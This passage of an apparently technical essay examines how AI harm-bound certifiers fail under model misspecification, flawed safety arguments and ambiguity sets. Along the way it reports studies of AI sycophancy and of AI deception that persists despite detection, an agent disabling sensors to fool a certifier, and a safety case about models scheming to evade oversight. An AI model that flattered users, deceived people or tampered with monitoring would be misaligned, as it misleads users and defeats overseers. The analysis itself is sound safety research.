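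A posterior can converge to the true value and still be far too narrow. Kleijn and van der Vaart consider a certifier that estimates an average from noisy measurements, assuming the noise has a standard deviation of one. The estimate converges to the true average whatever the real noise is, but the width of the posterior depends on the assumed standard deviation. If the real standard deviation is ten, a 95% posterior interval contains the true average only about 16% of the time.

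### Why the harm bound does not carry over

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online note about the harm bound, claims that "misspecification voids the guarantee entirely" and leaves no approximately correct fallback. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the note under its rule against AI-assisted writing, but the objection is a natural one. Bengio and colleagues seem to answer it in part by noting that, for independent data, the convergence result can still hold in practice if one replaces the true theory with the theories closest to it.

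When no theory is true, the theory closest to the truth may still have the highest posterior after enough data. The product rule then gives an upper bound on the probability of harm according to that theory. But the theory may be badly wrong about harm, so the true probability could exceed the bound.

For example, suppose harm occurs when some reading deviates from its average by more than six units. The readings really follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails than the normal distribution, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. The certifier considers only normal distributions, with means and standard deviations to two decimal places. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is a constant plus

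log σ + (1 + μ²) / (2σ²),

which is smallest at μ = 0 and σ = 1. The posterior settles on the standard normal, which has the correct mean and variance. It gives a deviation beyond six a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹, but the true probability is 1.9 × 10⁻³, nearly a million times higher.

The certifier's set contains a theory with the right probability of harm, the normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.93. But this theory predicts ordinary readings worse than the standard normal does, by about 0.29 nats per reading, so a hundred readings typically reduce its odds by a factor of more than a trillion. Whatever cut-off α the designers choose, the credible set will eventually exclude it, and the worst-case probability of harm over the set will fall towards 2 × 10⁻⁹.

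The theorem rules this out for a true theory but not for a false one. In this example, each reading increases the ratio of the standard normal's posterior to the wider normal's by more than 30% on average.

KL divergence is a poor guide to harm because it weights each error by how often the event happens. Suppose a catastrophe has a true probability of one in a million, and a theory that is otherwise correct assigns it a probability of one in a trillion. The theory's divergence from the truth is only about 0.000013 nats per observation. A tiny improvement in predicting everyday events can therefore outweigh a millionfold error in the probability of catastrophe.

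### How much of the guarantee survives

The theorem doesn't require a theory that is true in every respect. The proof uses the true theory's predictions of observations to keep that theory in the credible set, and uses its probability of harm only in the last step. The proof would also work with a theory that predicts the observations correctly but overestimates the probability of harm.

Some error about the observations is also tolerable. Suppose a theory overestimates harm, and no stream of data is more than twice as probable in the world as under the theory. Any event with a probability of at most δ under the theory then has a probability of at most 2δ in the world, so the risk that the theory drops out of the credible set at most doubles. But small errors can compound. If each observation can be 1% more probable in the world than under the theory, then after 1,000 observations the bound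 can grow from δ to about 21,000δ, which is usually too large to be useful.

The claim that misspecification entirely voids the guarantee is too strong mathematically. In practice, it is nearly right for a certifier that doesn't know how its theories are wrong, because the certifier can't tell whether the errors are tolerable. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* also argues that assuming the set contains the true theory is circular, because checking this assumption amounts to checking the world model, which is the original safety problem. Checking that the set contains a theory that errs on the side of caution is easier, but still requires outside knowledge about harm. Methods that take the worst case within a stated distance of the model at least make the required knowledge explicit.

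### Errors that data reveal and errors they cannot

In the Student t example, about 19 of 10,000 readings would lie beyond six, while under the standard normal the chance of even one is about 2 in 100,000. An engineer who compared the readings with the model would reject it at once. Bayes' rule alone doesn't make this comparison, because it only ranks the theories in the set against one another.

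With less data the engineer might miss it, since a sample of 100 readings has an 83% chance of containing none beyond six. If harm required a deviation beyond 100, with a true probability of about 4 in ten million, even 10,000 readings would almost certainly contain no example. The engineer would have to infer the probability of harm from the distribution's shape at smaller deviations, which requires a further assumption.

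In a harder case, two theories make the same predictions about every possible observation and differ only about harm. Suppose the first has a prior of 99% and gives an action a 10⁻⁹ probability of harm, and the second has a prior of 1% and gives it 10⁻². No data can change these figures. If the certifier has both theories and α is below 1%, its bound is 10⁻². If nobody thought of the second theory, its bound is 10⁻⁹, and the first theory will still pass every test against the data. Here the certifier's caution comes entirely from the prior and from which theories someone thought to list.

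Bengio and colleagues discuss tampering using two theories, "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded", which are of this kind only while the sensors work. If an agent disables a sensor and causes harm, the record shows no harm, as the "recorded" theory predicts. If the "occurred" theory gave that record a probability of 1%, one false record would cut its odds relative to the "recorded" theory by a factor of 100, and five would cut them by a factor of ten billion.

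This evidence is misleading, but Bayes' rule handles it correctly. The theorem's guarantee covers whichever theory generates the data. Once the sensor is broken, that is the theory about records, so the theory people care about can drop out of the credible set. A certifier that fails to block the first attempt at tampering may therefore be less able to recognise the next.

### Tempering the posterior

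The posterior can also go wrong when the closest theory is good and has a substantial prior. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) generated data in which, on average, half the points lay exactly at (0, 0). For the other points, x was a random number between −1 and 1, and y was pure noise around zero. The theories were polynomials of degree 0 to 50, each with the same amount of noise at every x. The closest theory was the flat line y = 0, which is also the best predictor of y.

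Given 100 points, the posterior favoured complicated curves that followed the noise and predicted badly. In related experiments with many independent input variables, the posterior moved to increasingly complex models as the sample grew. The points at (0, 0) caused these failures, even though they lay exactly on the correct line. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed them or gave every point the same noise level, ordinary Bayesian inference worked very well.

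This happens because a mixture of theories can predict better than any theory in it. The average over many bad curves gave the data a higher probability than the flat line did, so Bayes' rule favored the mixture even though each curve described the data poorly. The researchers showed this by simulation rather than proof, and they say that whether it happens with real data needs further study.

Their remedy is a tempered posterior, which gives the data less influence:

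P_η(τ | D) is proportional to P(D | τ)^η × P(τ)

The exponent η is the learning rate. At η = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and at η = 0 the data never change the certifier's prior. To choose η, the SafeBayes method goes through the data in order for several values of η. At each point it draws theories at random from the tempered posterior and measures how well each one predicts the next observation. It then picks the η with the lowest total error. Because it scores the theories one at a time, a mixture of bad theories no longer gets a good score. In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. When the model was correct, it did almost as well as ordinary Bayesian inference.

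A lower learning rate also widens the posterior, which can correct the false precision that Kleijn and van der Vaart describe. In the example with noisy measurements, an η of 0.01 would give intervals of the right width. The right value is harder to find when nobody knows the real noise. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) compares several ways to choose it.

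For rare harms, though, tempering mostly delays the failure. In the valve example, an η of 0.5 treats 1,000 openings as 500. The estimated chance of a burst rises to about 7 in a million, so the valve stays shut. After another 1,000 mild openings, the estimate is back to 1.5 in ten million and the certifier opens the valve, including on a freezing night. In the Student t example, any fixed η above zero leads to the same standard normal, only more slowly. SafeBayes would also be unlikely to select a small η there, since it does so only when the posterior fails to concentrate.

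Tempering also aims at a different kind of accuracy. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that the closest linear model gives the best predictions by squared error and correctly estimates how large that error will be. The standard normal in the Student t example has both properties. It correctly predicts an average squared deviation of one, but the probability it gives to deviations beyond six is too low by a factor of nearly a million.

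### When an agent's actions produce the evidence

So far, the data have come from a fixed source. But an AI agent partly chooses what it observes, so which theory is closest to the truth can depend on how the agent behaves. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines a stable state for this situation. The agent's strategy is the best one given its beliefs, and its beliefs include only the theories closest to the truth on the data that this strategy produces. The paper proves that if the agent's behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium.

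One of their examples is an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. Neither has any effect, and each performance is an independent draw from the same normal distribution. A below-average performance is, on average, 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, so the next one tends to be that much better. The instructor doesn't know about this regression to the mean and concludes that criticism helps and praise harms. The instructor is then tempted to criticise even slightly above-average performances, which changes the data. More experience won't correct the mistake, because the instructor has no theory in which feedback is useless and performances regress to the mean.

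*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) emphasises that in this framework the players trust the model fully, and only the outside analyst considers that it might be wrong. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies an agent that draws a theory at random from its posterior and takes the action that is best under that theory. In one case, the agent can settle permanently on either of two actions, each of which produces data that justify it, and which one it settles on may depend on chance. The data then do not constrain its beliefs about the action it gave up.

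Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this framework to AI in *Epistemic Traps*. In their model of sycophancy, an AI either flatters a user or answers honestly, and the user may approve or not. The AI wrongly assumes that the two approval rates add up to one. If it flatters a fraction f of the time, and the true approval rates are s for flattery and h for honesty, its estimate of the approval rate for flattery converges to

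f × s + (1 − f) × (1 − h)

The AI flatters if this estimate is above one half. Suppose users approve of 70% of flattering answers and 90% of honest ones. An AI that always flatters correctly learns that flattery earns 70% approval but infers that honesty would earn only 30%, so it keeps flattering. An AI that is always honest infers that flattery would earn only 10%, so it stays honest. Both behaviours are stable, although honesty earns more approval. In this model, honesty is the only lasting behaviour if users approve of more than half of honest answers and less than half of flattering ones. If they approve of less than half of each, the AI keeps switching.

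Their second model is closer to the certifier's problem because it concerns a misjudged risk. An AI chooses whether to deceive people and risk getting caught, and its estimate of that risk must stay within a fixed range. If it deceives, its estimate moves to the point in the range closest to the true risk. With the payoffs they use, deception is worthwhile only if the risk is below 45%. An AI whose range stops at 10% will therefore deceive forever, even if it gets caught every time. If an AI never deceives, it gets no data about the risk, so any estimate in its range can persist.

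Xu and colleagues tested both models' predictions on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Each language model played 50 rounds at a time and could see the last ten outcomes. The sycophancy results broadly matched the predicted pattern. The language models stayed honest in the predicted region and switched often when both approval rates were low. In the deception game, those whose prompt made them overconfident deceived nearly every time, even when the chance of getting caught approached 100%. Those with a pessimistic prompt almost never deceived, even when there was no risk.

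These experiments are weaker evidence than the theorems. A simple habit of repeating what worked and switching after a failure would produce much of the sycophancy pattern without any false theory. In the deception game, the researchers put the false beliefs into the prompt, so the results show that models can keep following an instruction despite contrary evidence, but not that ordinary training creates such beliefs.

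Xu and colleagues also criticise *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* for verifying a fixed policy in a fixed model, which ignores what the agent will later learn from its own actions. This criticism is fair, and it adds to the usual worry about misspecification. They propose calling an AI safe only if no behaviour that could persist under its theories is unsafe. But a certifier generally needs the true probabilities of the outcomes to work out which behaviours could persist, and doesn't have them. The exception is an AI whose theories all exaggerate the risk enough to rule out the unsafe action. This is the conservative model again, which also rules out the action when it is harmless.

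A set of theories that includes the true one may not be enough either. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, consider an agent that repeatedly chooses a quantity x, such as an advertising budget, and observes a result y = α + βx plus noise. Its prior covers all values of α and β, including the true ones. The agent has to vary x to learn β, but as its beliefs settle, so do its choices, and later data contain less and less information about β. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto prove that the estimate of β almost always converges to a wrong value for a broad class of smooth decision rules, including those of AI systems that maximise a short-term objective.

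The harm bound is compatible with this result because it guarantees only that the true theory stays in the credible set, not that the posterior converges to it. (Its theorem doesn't directly cover this case, since a continuous prior gives each exact pair of values a probability of zero.) The posterior in this model stays spread over many values of β because the agent never varies x enough to narrow it. A worst case over the plausible values could therefore still account for the true one, even though the average is wrong. A certifier that forbids every action with a plausible risk will face a similar limit on what it can learn, because it never observes the effects of those actions.

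## The chance that the safety argument itself is flawed

A certifier cannot tell from its own posterior that all its theories are false. Someone outside the calculation can still ask how often arguments of this kind are wrong, and adjust the certified figure. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out this adjustment for scientific reports that give a catastrophe a very low probability.

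### What a reported probability leaves out

Let X be the event that the catastrophe happens and A the event that the report's argument is sound. The report gives P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Readers want P(X), which also depends on what happens if the argument has a flaw (¬A):

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument very solid and gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The second term is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, which brings P(X) to just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Because the report's estimate contributes so little to this total, refining it from one in a billion to one in a trillion would lower P(X) by only about 0.1%.

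The same correction applies to a report that calls the catastrophe impossible, because P(X) can be well above zero even when P(X | A) = 0. Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, makes the same distinction for everyday predictions, such as an election model's near-certain forecast of the winner.

The harm bound is also a P(X | A), because its theorem assumes that the certifier's set of theories contains the true one. Lowering δ and the bound to one in a million does not reduce the doubt about that assumption.

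One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of P(¬A). Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate is probably higher. But a safety analysis for a famous experiment is checked more carefully than most papers, and some flaws don't affect the conclusion. The retraction rate is therefore only a rough guide, but it makes an error rate of one in a billion very hard to believe.

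### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues split it into three parts:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

T means that the background theories are adequate, M that the model built from them is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many problems, but not for the orbits of electrons. A theory here is a broad body of science, so the certifier's theories are closer to what Ord and colleagues call models.

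Calculation errors are common even when lives depend on the answer. In hospital studies, about 1–2% of drug doses were wrong. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are more careful and suggest an error rate of about one in a thousand for each simple calculation. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used Imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Designers at Los Alamos predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test of March 1954 would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the physics, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were excellent physicists who knew the stakes, so it is difficult to dismiss model error as a result of careless work.

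Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth shows how a theory can fail. Kelvin calculated from the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its real age. His calculation left out radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from within and was still unknown. Ord and colleagues point out that leaving it out today would be a model error, but in Kelvin's time physical theory itself was incomplete. The frost in the valve example is like Castle Bravo, because metallurgists know that some steels turn brittle in the cold, but the certifier's theories omit this.

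A machine-checked proof removes doubt about the calculations (C), except for possible faults in the proof checker or the hardware, but it doesn't reduce doubt about the background theory (T) or the model (M). Suppose the theory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being inadequate, and the model and the calculations each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. The argument then has about a 0.21% chance of being flawed. A perfect proof reduces this to 0.11%, which is still too high to certify a risk of one in a million unless P(X | ¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is below about one in a thousand.

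### A trusted assumption that failed

In October 2026, an AI model at OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a premise of many proofs in computer science. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to n variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm takes fewer steps than this for every such c once n is large enough. OpenAI also published a version of the proof, with a slightly weaker bound, for the proof checker Lean.

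Experts had known that such assumptions might be false. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Lance Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in several of them, including a stronger version of this hypothesis, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. The evidence for them was mostly that people had tried and failed to disprove them. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a two-year-old list of reasons for believing similar conjectures, two of which were also disproved that October. The first reason is that many people had looked for faster algorithms without finding any, which the list describes as worth noting but not mathematical evidence.

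Failed attempts to refute a conjecture are weaker evidence for it when the people trying are less capable. When AI systems began searching too, the evidence for several conjectures weakened at the same time, so anyone who had treated the conjectures as independent would have been overconfident.

The theorems that assumed the hypothesis are still correct. One of them is that if the hypothesis holds, finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network takes exponential time. The proof checker Lean would accept a proof of that theorem today, although the theorem is no longer a reason to think the problem is hard. A certificate that rests on a false premise can pass a proof checker in the same way.

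Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement expresses the intended claim. Szeider checked the refutation's statement by hand in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found it correct. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm is no better than trying every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The hypothesis is therefore false, but it may still be adequate, in Ord and colleagues' sense, for an engineer who needs a formula with a few thousand variables to be hard. Nobody relying on the hypothesis before the refutation could have known that its failure would be so harmless in practice.

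### The collider that might have eaten the Earth

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started running at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter made of three kinds of quark instead of the usual two. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could attract atomic nuclei, absorb them and grow until it consumed the planet. The Brookhaven safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 2000), concluded that such scenarios were "firmly excluded by compelling arguments".

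One of these arguments is that cosmic rays have produced similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years, and the Moon is still there. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) noticed that this may not show colliders are safe, because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would move at nearly the speed of light and probably break up, while one from two colliding beams could be slow enough to survive. They therefore looked at head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Any slow strangelets these produced would gather in interstellar gas, end up in new stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae.

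Astronomers see about five supernovae per galaxy every thousand years. Dar and colleagues reasoned that strangelets could not be raising that rate by more than 50% without anyone noticing. This limits the probability of a dangerous strangelet to 10⁻¹⁹ per collision, and with 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the annual risk is below 2 × 10⁻⁹. They concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years.

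Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument has about a 0.3% chance, which they say easily overshadows the estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁹. Strictly, the estimate should be compared with this 0.3% multiplied by P(X | ¬A), and that product is smaller than the estimate if P(X | ¬A) is below about 7 in ten million. Some mistakes would also be harmless because Dar and colleagues deliberately chose pessimistic values at many steps, but pessimistic values do not help if the reasoning in a step is wrong.

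In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) found several steps in the safety argument that could be wrong. For instance, strangelets might decay after anything from a millionth of a second to a million years. Strangelets made at RHIC could then still destroy the Earth, while almost none of those in space would last long enough to reach a star. Kent argues that bounding the probability of catastrophe requires us to be at least as confident in every hypothesis behind the bound as the bound implies. This is slightly too strict, since a hypothesis can be false without a catastrophe following, but Ord and colleagues later expressed the same concern as an equation. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2004) calculates that the Moon's survival, on the Brookhaven review's most conservative assumptions, supports no bound lower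 than 1 in 36,788.

A different flaw affected arguments from the Earth's own survival. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) points out that observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived. Even if a typical region of space were sterilised every 10,000 years, any surviving observers would see a long history without disaster. This mattered most for vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered space expands at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming or observe its effects elsewhere. It did not undermine the strangelet figure, because that was based on the fate of other stars.

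Tegmark and Bostrom replaced the argument with one based on when the Earth formed. If catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They inferred a rate of at most one catastrophe per billion years. They calculated an annual risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² by assuming that nature triggers such events at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do.

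Kent then found a flaw in the correction. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (Kent, 2005) argues that if catastrophes only destroy planets that already exist, a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years is the same whenever it formed, so the formation date is not evidence about the risk. This is right for strangelets and black holes but not for vacuum decay, which would also stop planets from forming later. Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent in the extended version of their paper and rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay. Kent's other objection is harder to answer. On conservative assumptions, the Brookhaven review supports a factor of only 10, not 1,000, and nobody had shown that the chance of those assumptions being right was small compared with 10⁻¹².

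RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom published their paper. Experts kept finding flaws in short safety arguments on which a great deal depended, although none of these flaws revealed an actual danger.

The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, is better protected because it makes three successive arguments about black holes. Several physical theories imply that any black hole the collider made would evaporate immediately. If this is wrong, black holes would have to lose their electric charge quickly for those from a collider to be dangerous while those from cosmic rays are harmless, and a black hole that could not evaporate probably could not lose its charge either. If this is wrong too, stable and neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter within the Earth's lifetime, or would already have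 destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. No argument made by people has so small a chance of being wrong. Ord and colleagues calculate that if society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A) would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, P(X | ¬A) would have to be below 0.15%. They consider it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. The assumption may not be very bold, since even if all three arguments failed, a catastrophe would still require the LHC to be able to make black holes, but that is a further argument that someone would have to make.

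### Objections to the correction

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, extra uncertainty can lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it. But the equation raises the estimate whenever P(X | ¬A) is greater than P(X | A), and for a reported probability of one in a billion, almost any fallback value is greater. This reasoning works for estimates but needs some care with a certificate, which gives an upper bound. A faulty proof that a risk is below one in a million does no damage if the risk is below one in a million anyway.

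It is reasonable to demand an allowance for flaws even though every new argument could have a flaw of its own. A second, independent argument reduces the doubt without removing it, and a small remaining doubt is acceptable if the stakes aren't too high. But this works only to the extent that the arguments are independent, and their independence is often doubtful.

The best-known objection is that this reasoning would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects pencils to the end of the world, so not dropping the pencil seems equally likely to cause it, and the two risks cancel. This answer relies on people having no idea which choice is riskier, so it does not cover actions for which someone can describe how harm might happen. For those actions, the certifier has to compare acting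 with not acting, as Ammann's proposed bound relative to doing nothing would.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a related puzzle called Pascal's mugging, in which a person gives in to an absurd threat because the threatened loss is so enormous. It argues that the puzzle is irrelevant to AI risk because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair defence of taking AI risk as a whole seriously, but it is little help to a certifier that must judge single actions with claimed risks of one in a million.

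The argument of Ord and colleagues might itself be flawed. They accept this and suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance that readers should take reports at face value. The estimate in their example then becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the reported figure. This reply succeeds in defending the equation, but the weak point is the value assumed for P(X | ¬A). If that value were one in ten million instead of one in a thousand, the correction would add only 10% to the reported figure.

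### Where the missing number could come from

The most cautious choice is to set P(X | ¬A) to one, which assumes that any flaw in the argument leads to catastrophe. Then P(X) is at most P(X | A) + P(¬A), and certifying a risk of one in a million requires an argument with less than a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. This bound is valid, but nobody could meet that requirement for an action in the open world. The bound is also far too pessimistic, judging by the harmless flaws in the collider arguments.

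A more natural choice is the probability one would have given before seeing the argument. Suppose that across the chemical industry, one in a thousand openings of a valve like this one bursts a pipe. The plant's certifier puts the chance of a burst at 1.5 in ten million, and the operators may open the valve only if the chance is below one in a million. If the certifier's argument has a 1% chance of a flaw, and the industry rate applies when it does, the total chance of a burst is about one in 100,000 and the valve stays shut. The operators could open it only if the chance of a flaw were below about 1 in 1,200.

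Even this may be too optimistic, because the right probability depends on what the flaw is. If nobody thought of frost and the night is freezing, it is one in two. An AI agent that looked for actions the certifier wrongly approves could raise P(X | ¬A) further.

There is no industry rate for harms that end the world, because anyone alive to count the times a failed safety argument led to one would always count zero. Smaller harms give some information, and Ord and colleagues recommend testing a risk model on minor, more common accidents of the same kind. The only other source of information is a second argument that covers the case where the first one fails, as in the LHC analysis. Only someone's judgement supports the last argument in any such series.

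### What a second argument adds

If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if one in ten of the flaws in the first argument also affects the second, the chance is one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher. Climate scientists face the same problem when they combine separate lines of evidence about climate sensitivity.

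*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) examines how the argument for a safety claim can be flawed when the claim is about safety software, such as a program that shuts down a reactor. The claim is that the software fails less than once in a thousand times when needed. One argument, or "leg", is that the software has passed thousands of tests. The other is a formal verification that it meets its specification. The specification may be wrong, and so may the test oracle, the procedure for deciding whether the software responded correctly to each test. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that software always passes if the specification or oracle used to judge it is wrong. They then calculate the doubt, which is the probability that the claim is false given that the software has passed both the tests and the verification.

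In one of their examples, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and the two together leave 0.045. This is a large improvement, but multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would give 0.014.

The overlap can matter much more than that. In another example, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the oracle is right whenever the specification is wrong, the final doubt is 0.00022. If the oracle is wrong every time the specification is, perhaps because the same people misunderstood the same requirement, the doubt is 0.098, about 450 times higher. The test results and the proof look the same either way.

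Adding a second leg to a safety argument can lower overall confidence, even when that leg supports the claim on its own. In an example from Littlewood and Wright, confidence starts at 80% and rises to 96.6% after successful verification alone or 99.96% after successful tests alone. With both, it is only 96.7%, so adding verification to the tests lowers it. The example assumes that very little software is perfect, so very little would pass verification against a correct specification, while all software would pass against a wrong one. Passing is therefore a sign that the specification may be wrong. When it is wrong, the oracle used to judge the test results usually is too, which casts doubt on the tests. Littlewood and Wright concede that perhaps no real expert holds such beliefs, but the example shows that more favorable evidence does not always increase confidence.

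A certifier for AI actions would often rely on arguments that share a weakness. At the chemical plant, the clean record and the corrosion calculation both ignore temperature, so neither is a good reason to open the valve on a freezing night. Two AI verifiers trained on similar data would probably share many blind spots. A second argument is most valuable when different people make it using a different world model and specification, but this also takes the most work. Both Kent and Ord et al. suggest having a separate team try to demonstrate the danger, which at least gives someone a reason to look for an assumption that all the arguments share.

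### Confidence in AI safety cases

AI developers have begun to write safety cases, structured arguments with evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases about AI alignment differ significantly from established practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that a model is unable to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden goals while evading oversight. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the case did not analyze how critical each claim is or how much confidence it needs. DeepMind had listed some possible objections but maintained that the case would still hold in the near future. The review recommends that developers state their confidence in the main claim, or at least identify the weakest parts, and that reviewers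 form their own view before reading the developer's.

Part of the DeepMind case's weakness is in its evidence, which relies on proxy tasks that test whether an AI model has the skills scheming would require. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes an analysis by Barrett and colleagues, who found that these tasks only weakly confirm the stronger claims based on them, such as that the AI lacks the stealth of a top human expert in real use. In the terms of Ord and colleagues, this is doubt about the argument's model, so checking the test scores would not reduce it.

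Some specialists doubt that a single number can describe how far to trust a safety case. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) proposes judging the support for the case, the attempts to defeat it and the doubts that remain. This seems a sensible way to assess a case's quality, but anyone who certifies a risk below one in a million has committed to a number, and even a rough estimate of the doubt can justify rejecting it. If a reviewer thinks the argument has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, and that a flaw would have at least a one-in-a-hundred chance of leading to harm, they must put the total risk at one in 100,000 or more.

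## Bounds that allow for a stated amount of model error

A reviewer who distrusts a safety argument can raise the certified probability of harm afterwards, but the certifier can also allow for model error while calculating it. The certifier assumes that the true distribution lies within a stated distance of its world model, then reports the highest probability of harm under any distribution within that distance. If the true distribution is in this set, called an ambiguity set, the bound holds even though the model is wrong. The certifier therefore has to know how far its model could be from the true distribution.

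### Five kinds of ambiguity set

The common sets differ in how they measure distance. In a contamination set, the world follows the model with probability 1 − ε and can do anything with probability ε. In a total-variation set, no event's probability differs from its probability in the model by more than ε. A KL set limits the KL divergence of the world from the model to κ nats.

A chi-square set limits the average squared relative error, weighted by the model's probabilities. The relative error for an outcome is the world's probability divided by the model's, minus one. In a density-ratio set, no outcome is more than Λ times as probable in the world as in the model. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) calls a density-ratio set a budgeted set.

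Let p be the model's probability of harm and q the highest probability of harm under any distribution in the set. The smallest change to the model that raises the probability of harm to a given level multiplies the probability of every harmful outcome by one factor and shrinks the probability of every harmless outcome by another, so the formulas involve only p and q.

| Set and radius | Worst-case probability of harm q | q if p = 10⁻⁶ | p needed for q = 10⁻⁶ |
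|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination, ε = 0.001 | (1 − ε)p + ε | 10⁻³ | impossible |
| Total variation, ε = 0.001 | p + ε | 10⁻³ | impossible |
| KL, κ = 0.01 nats | largest q with q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ κ | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴³⁴⁹ |
| Chi-square, ρ = 0.01 | p + √(ρp(1 − p)) | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Density ratio, Λ = 10 | Λp | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |

Depending on the set, a modelled risk of one in a million becomes a bound between 1 in 100,000 and about 1 in 640. The radii are in different units, so none of these sets is simply more conservative than another, but an engineer could easily regard any of them as a modest allowance for model error.

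The last column gives the limit that an action's probability of catastrophe must meet in the model to stay below one in a million under every distribution in the set. *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (2024) calls a limit rescaled in this way a "perturbed risk level". With a total-variation radius of 0.001, no action can pass, because the radius alone is a thousand times one in a million. With the KL set, an action could pass in principle, but the limit is 10⁻⁴³⁴⁹, and no physical model could support a probability that small.

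Distances with the same name can have different definitions, which changes the bound. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) defines the variation distance as twice the one used here, so a radius of 0.001 there adds only 0.0005 to the bound. Some authors also put a factor of one half in front of the chi-square distance, which would raise the table's 10⁻⁴ to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴.

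### Why rare harms make the choice matter

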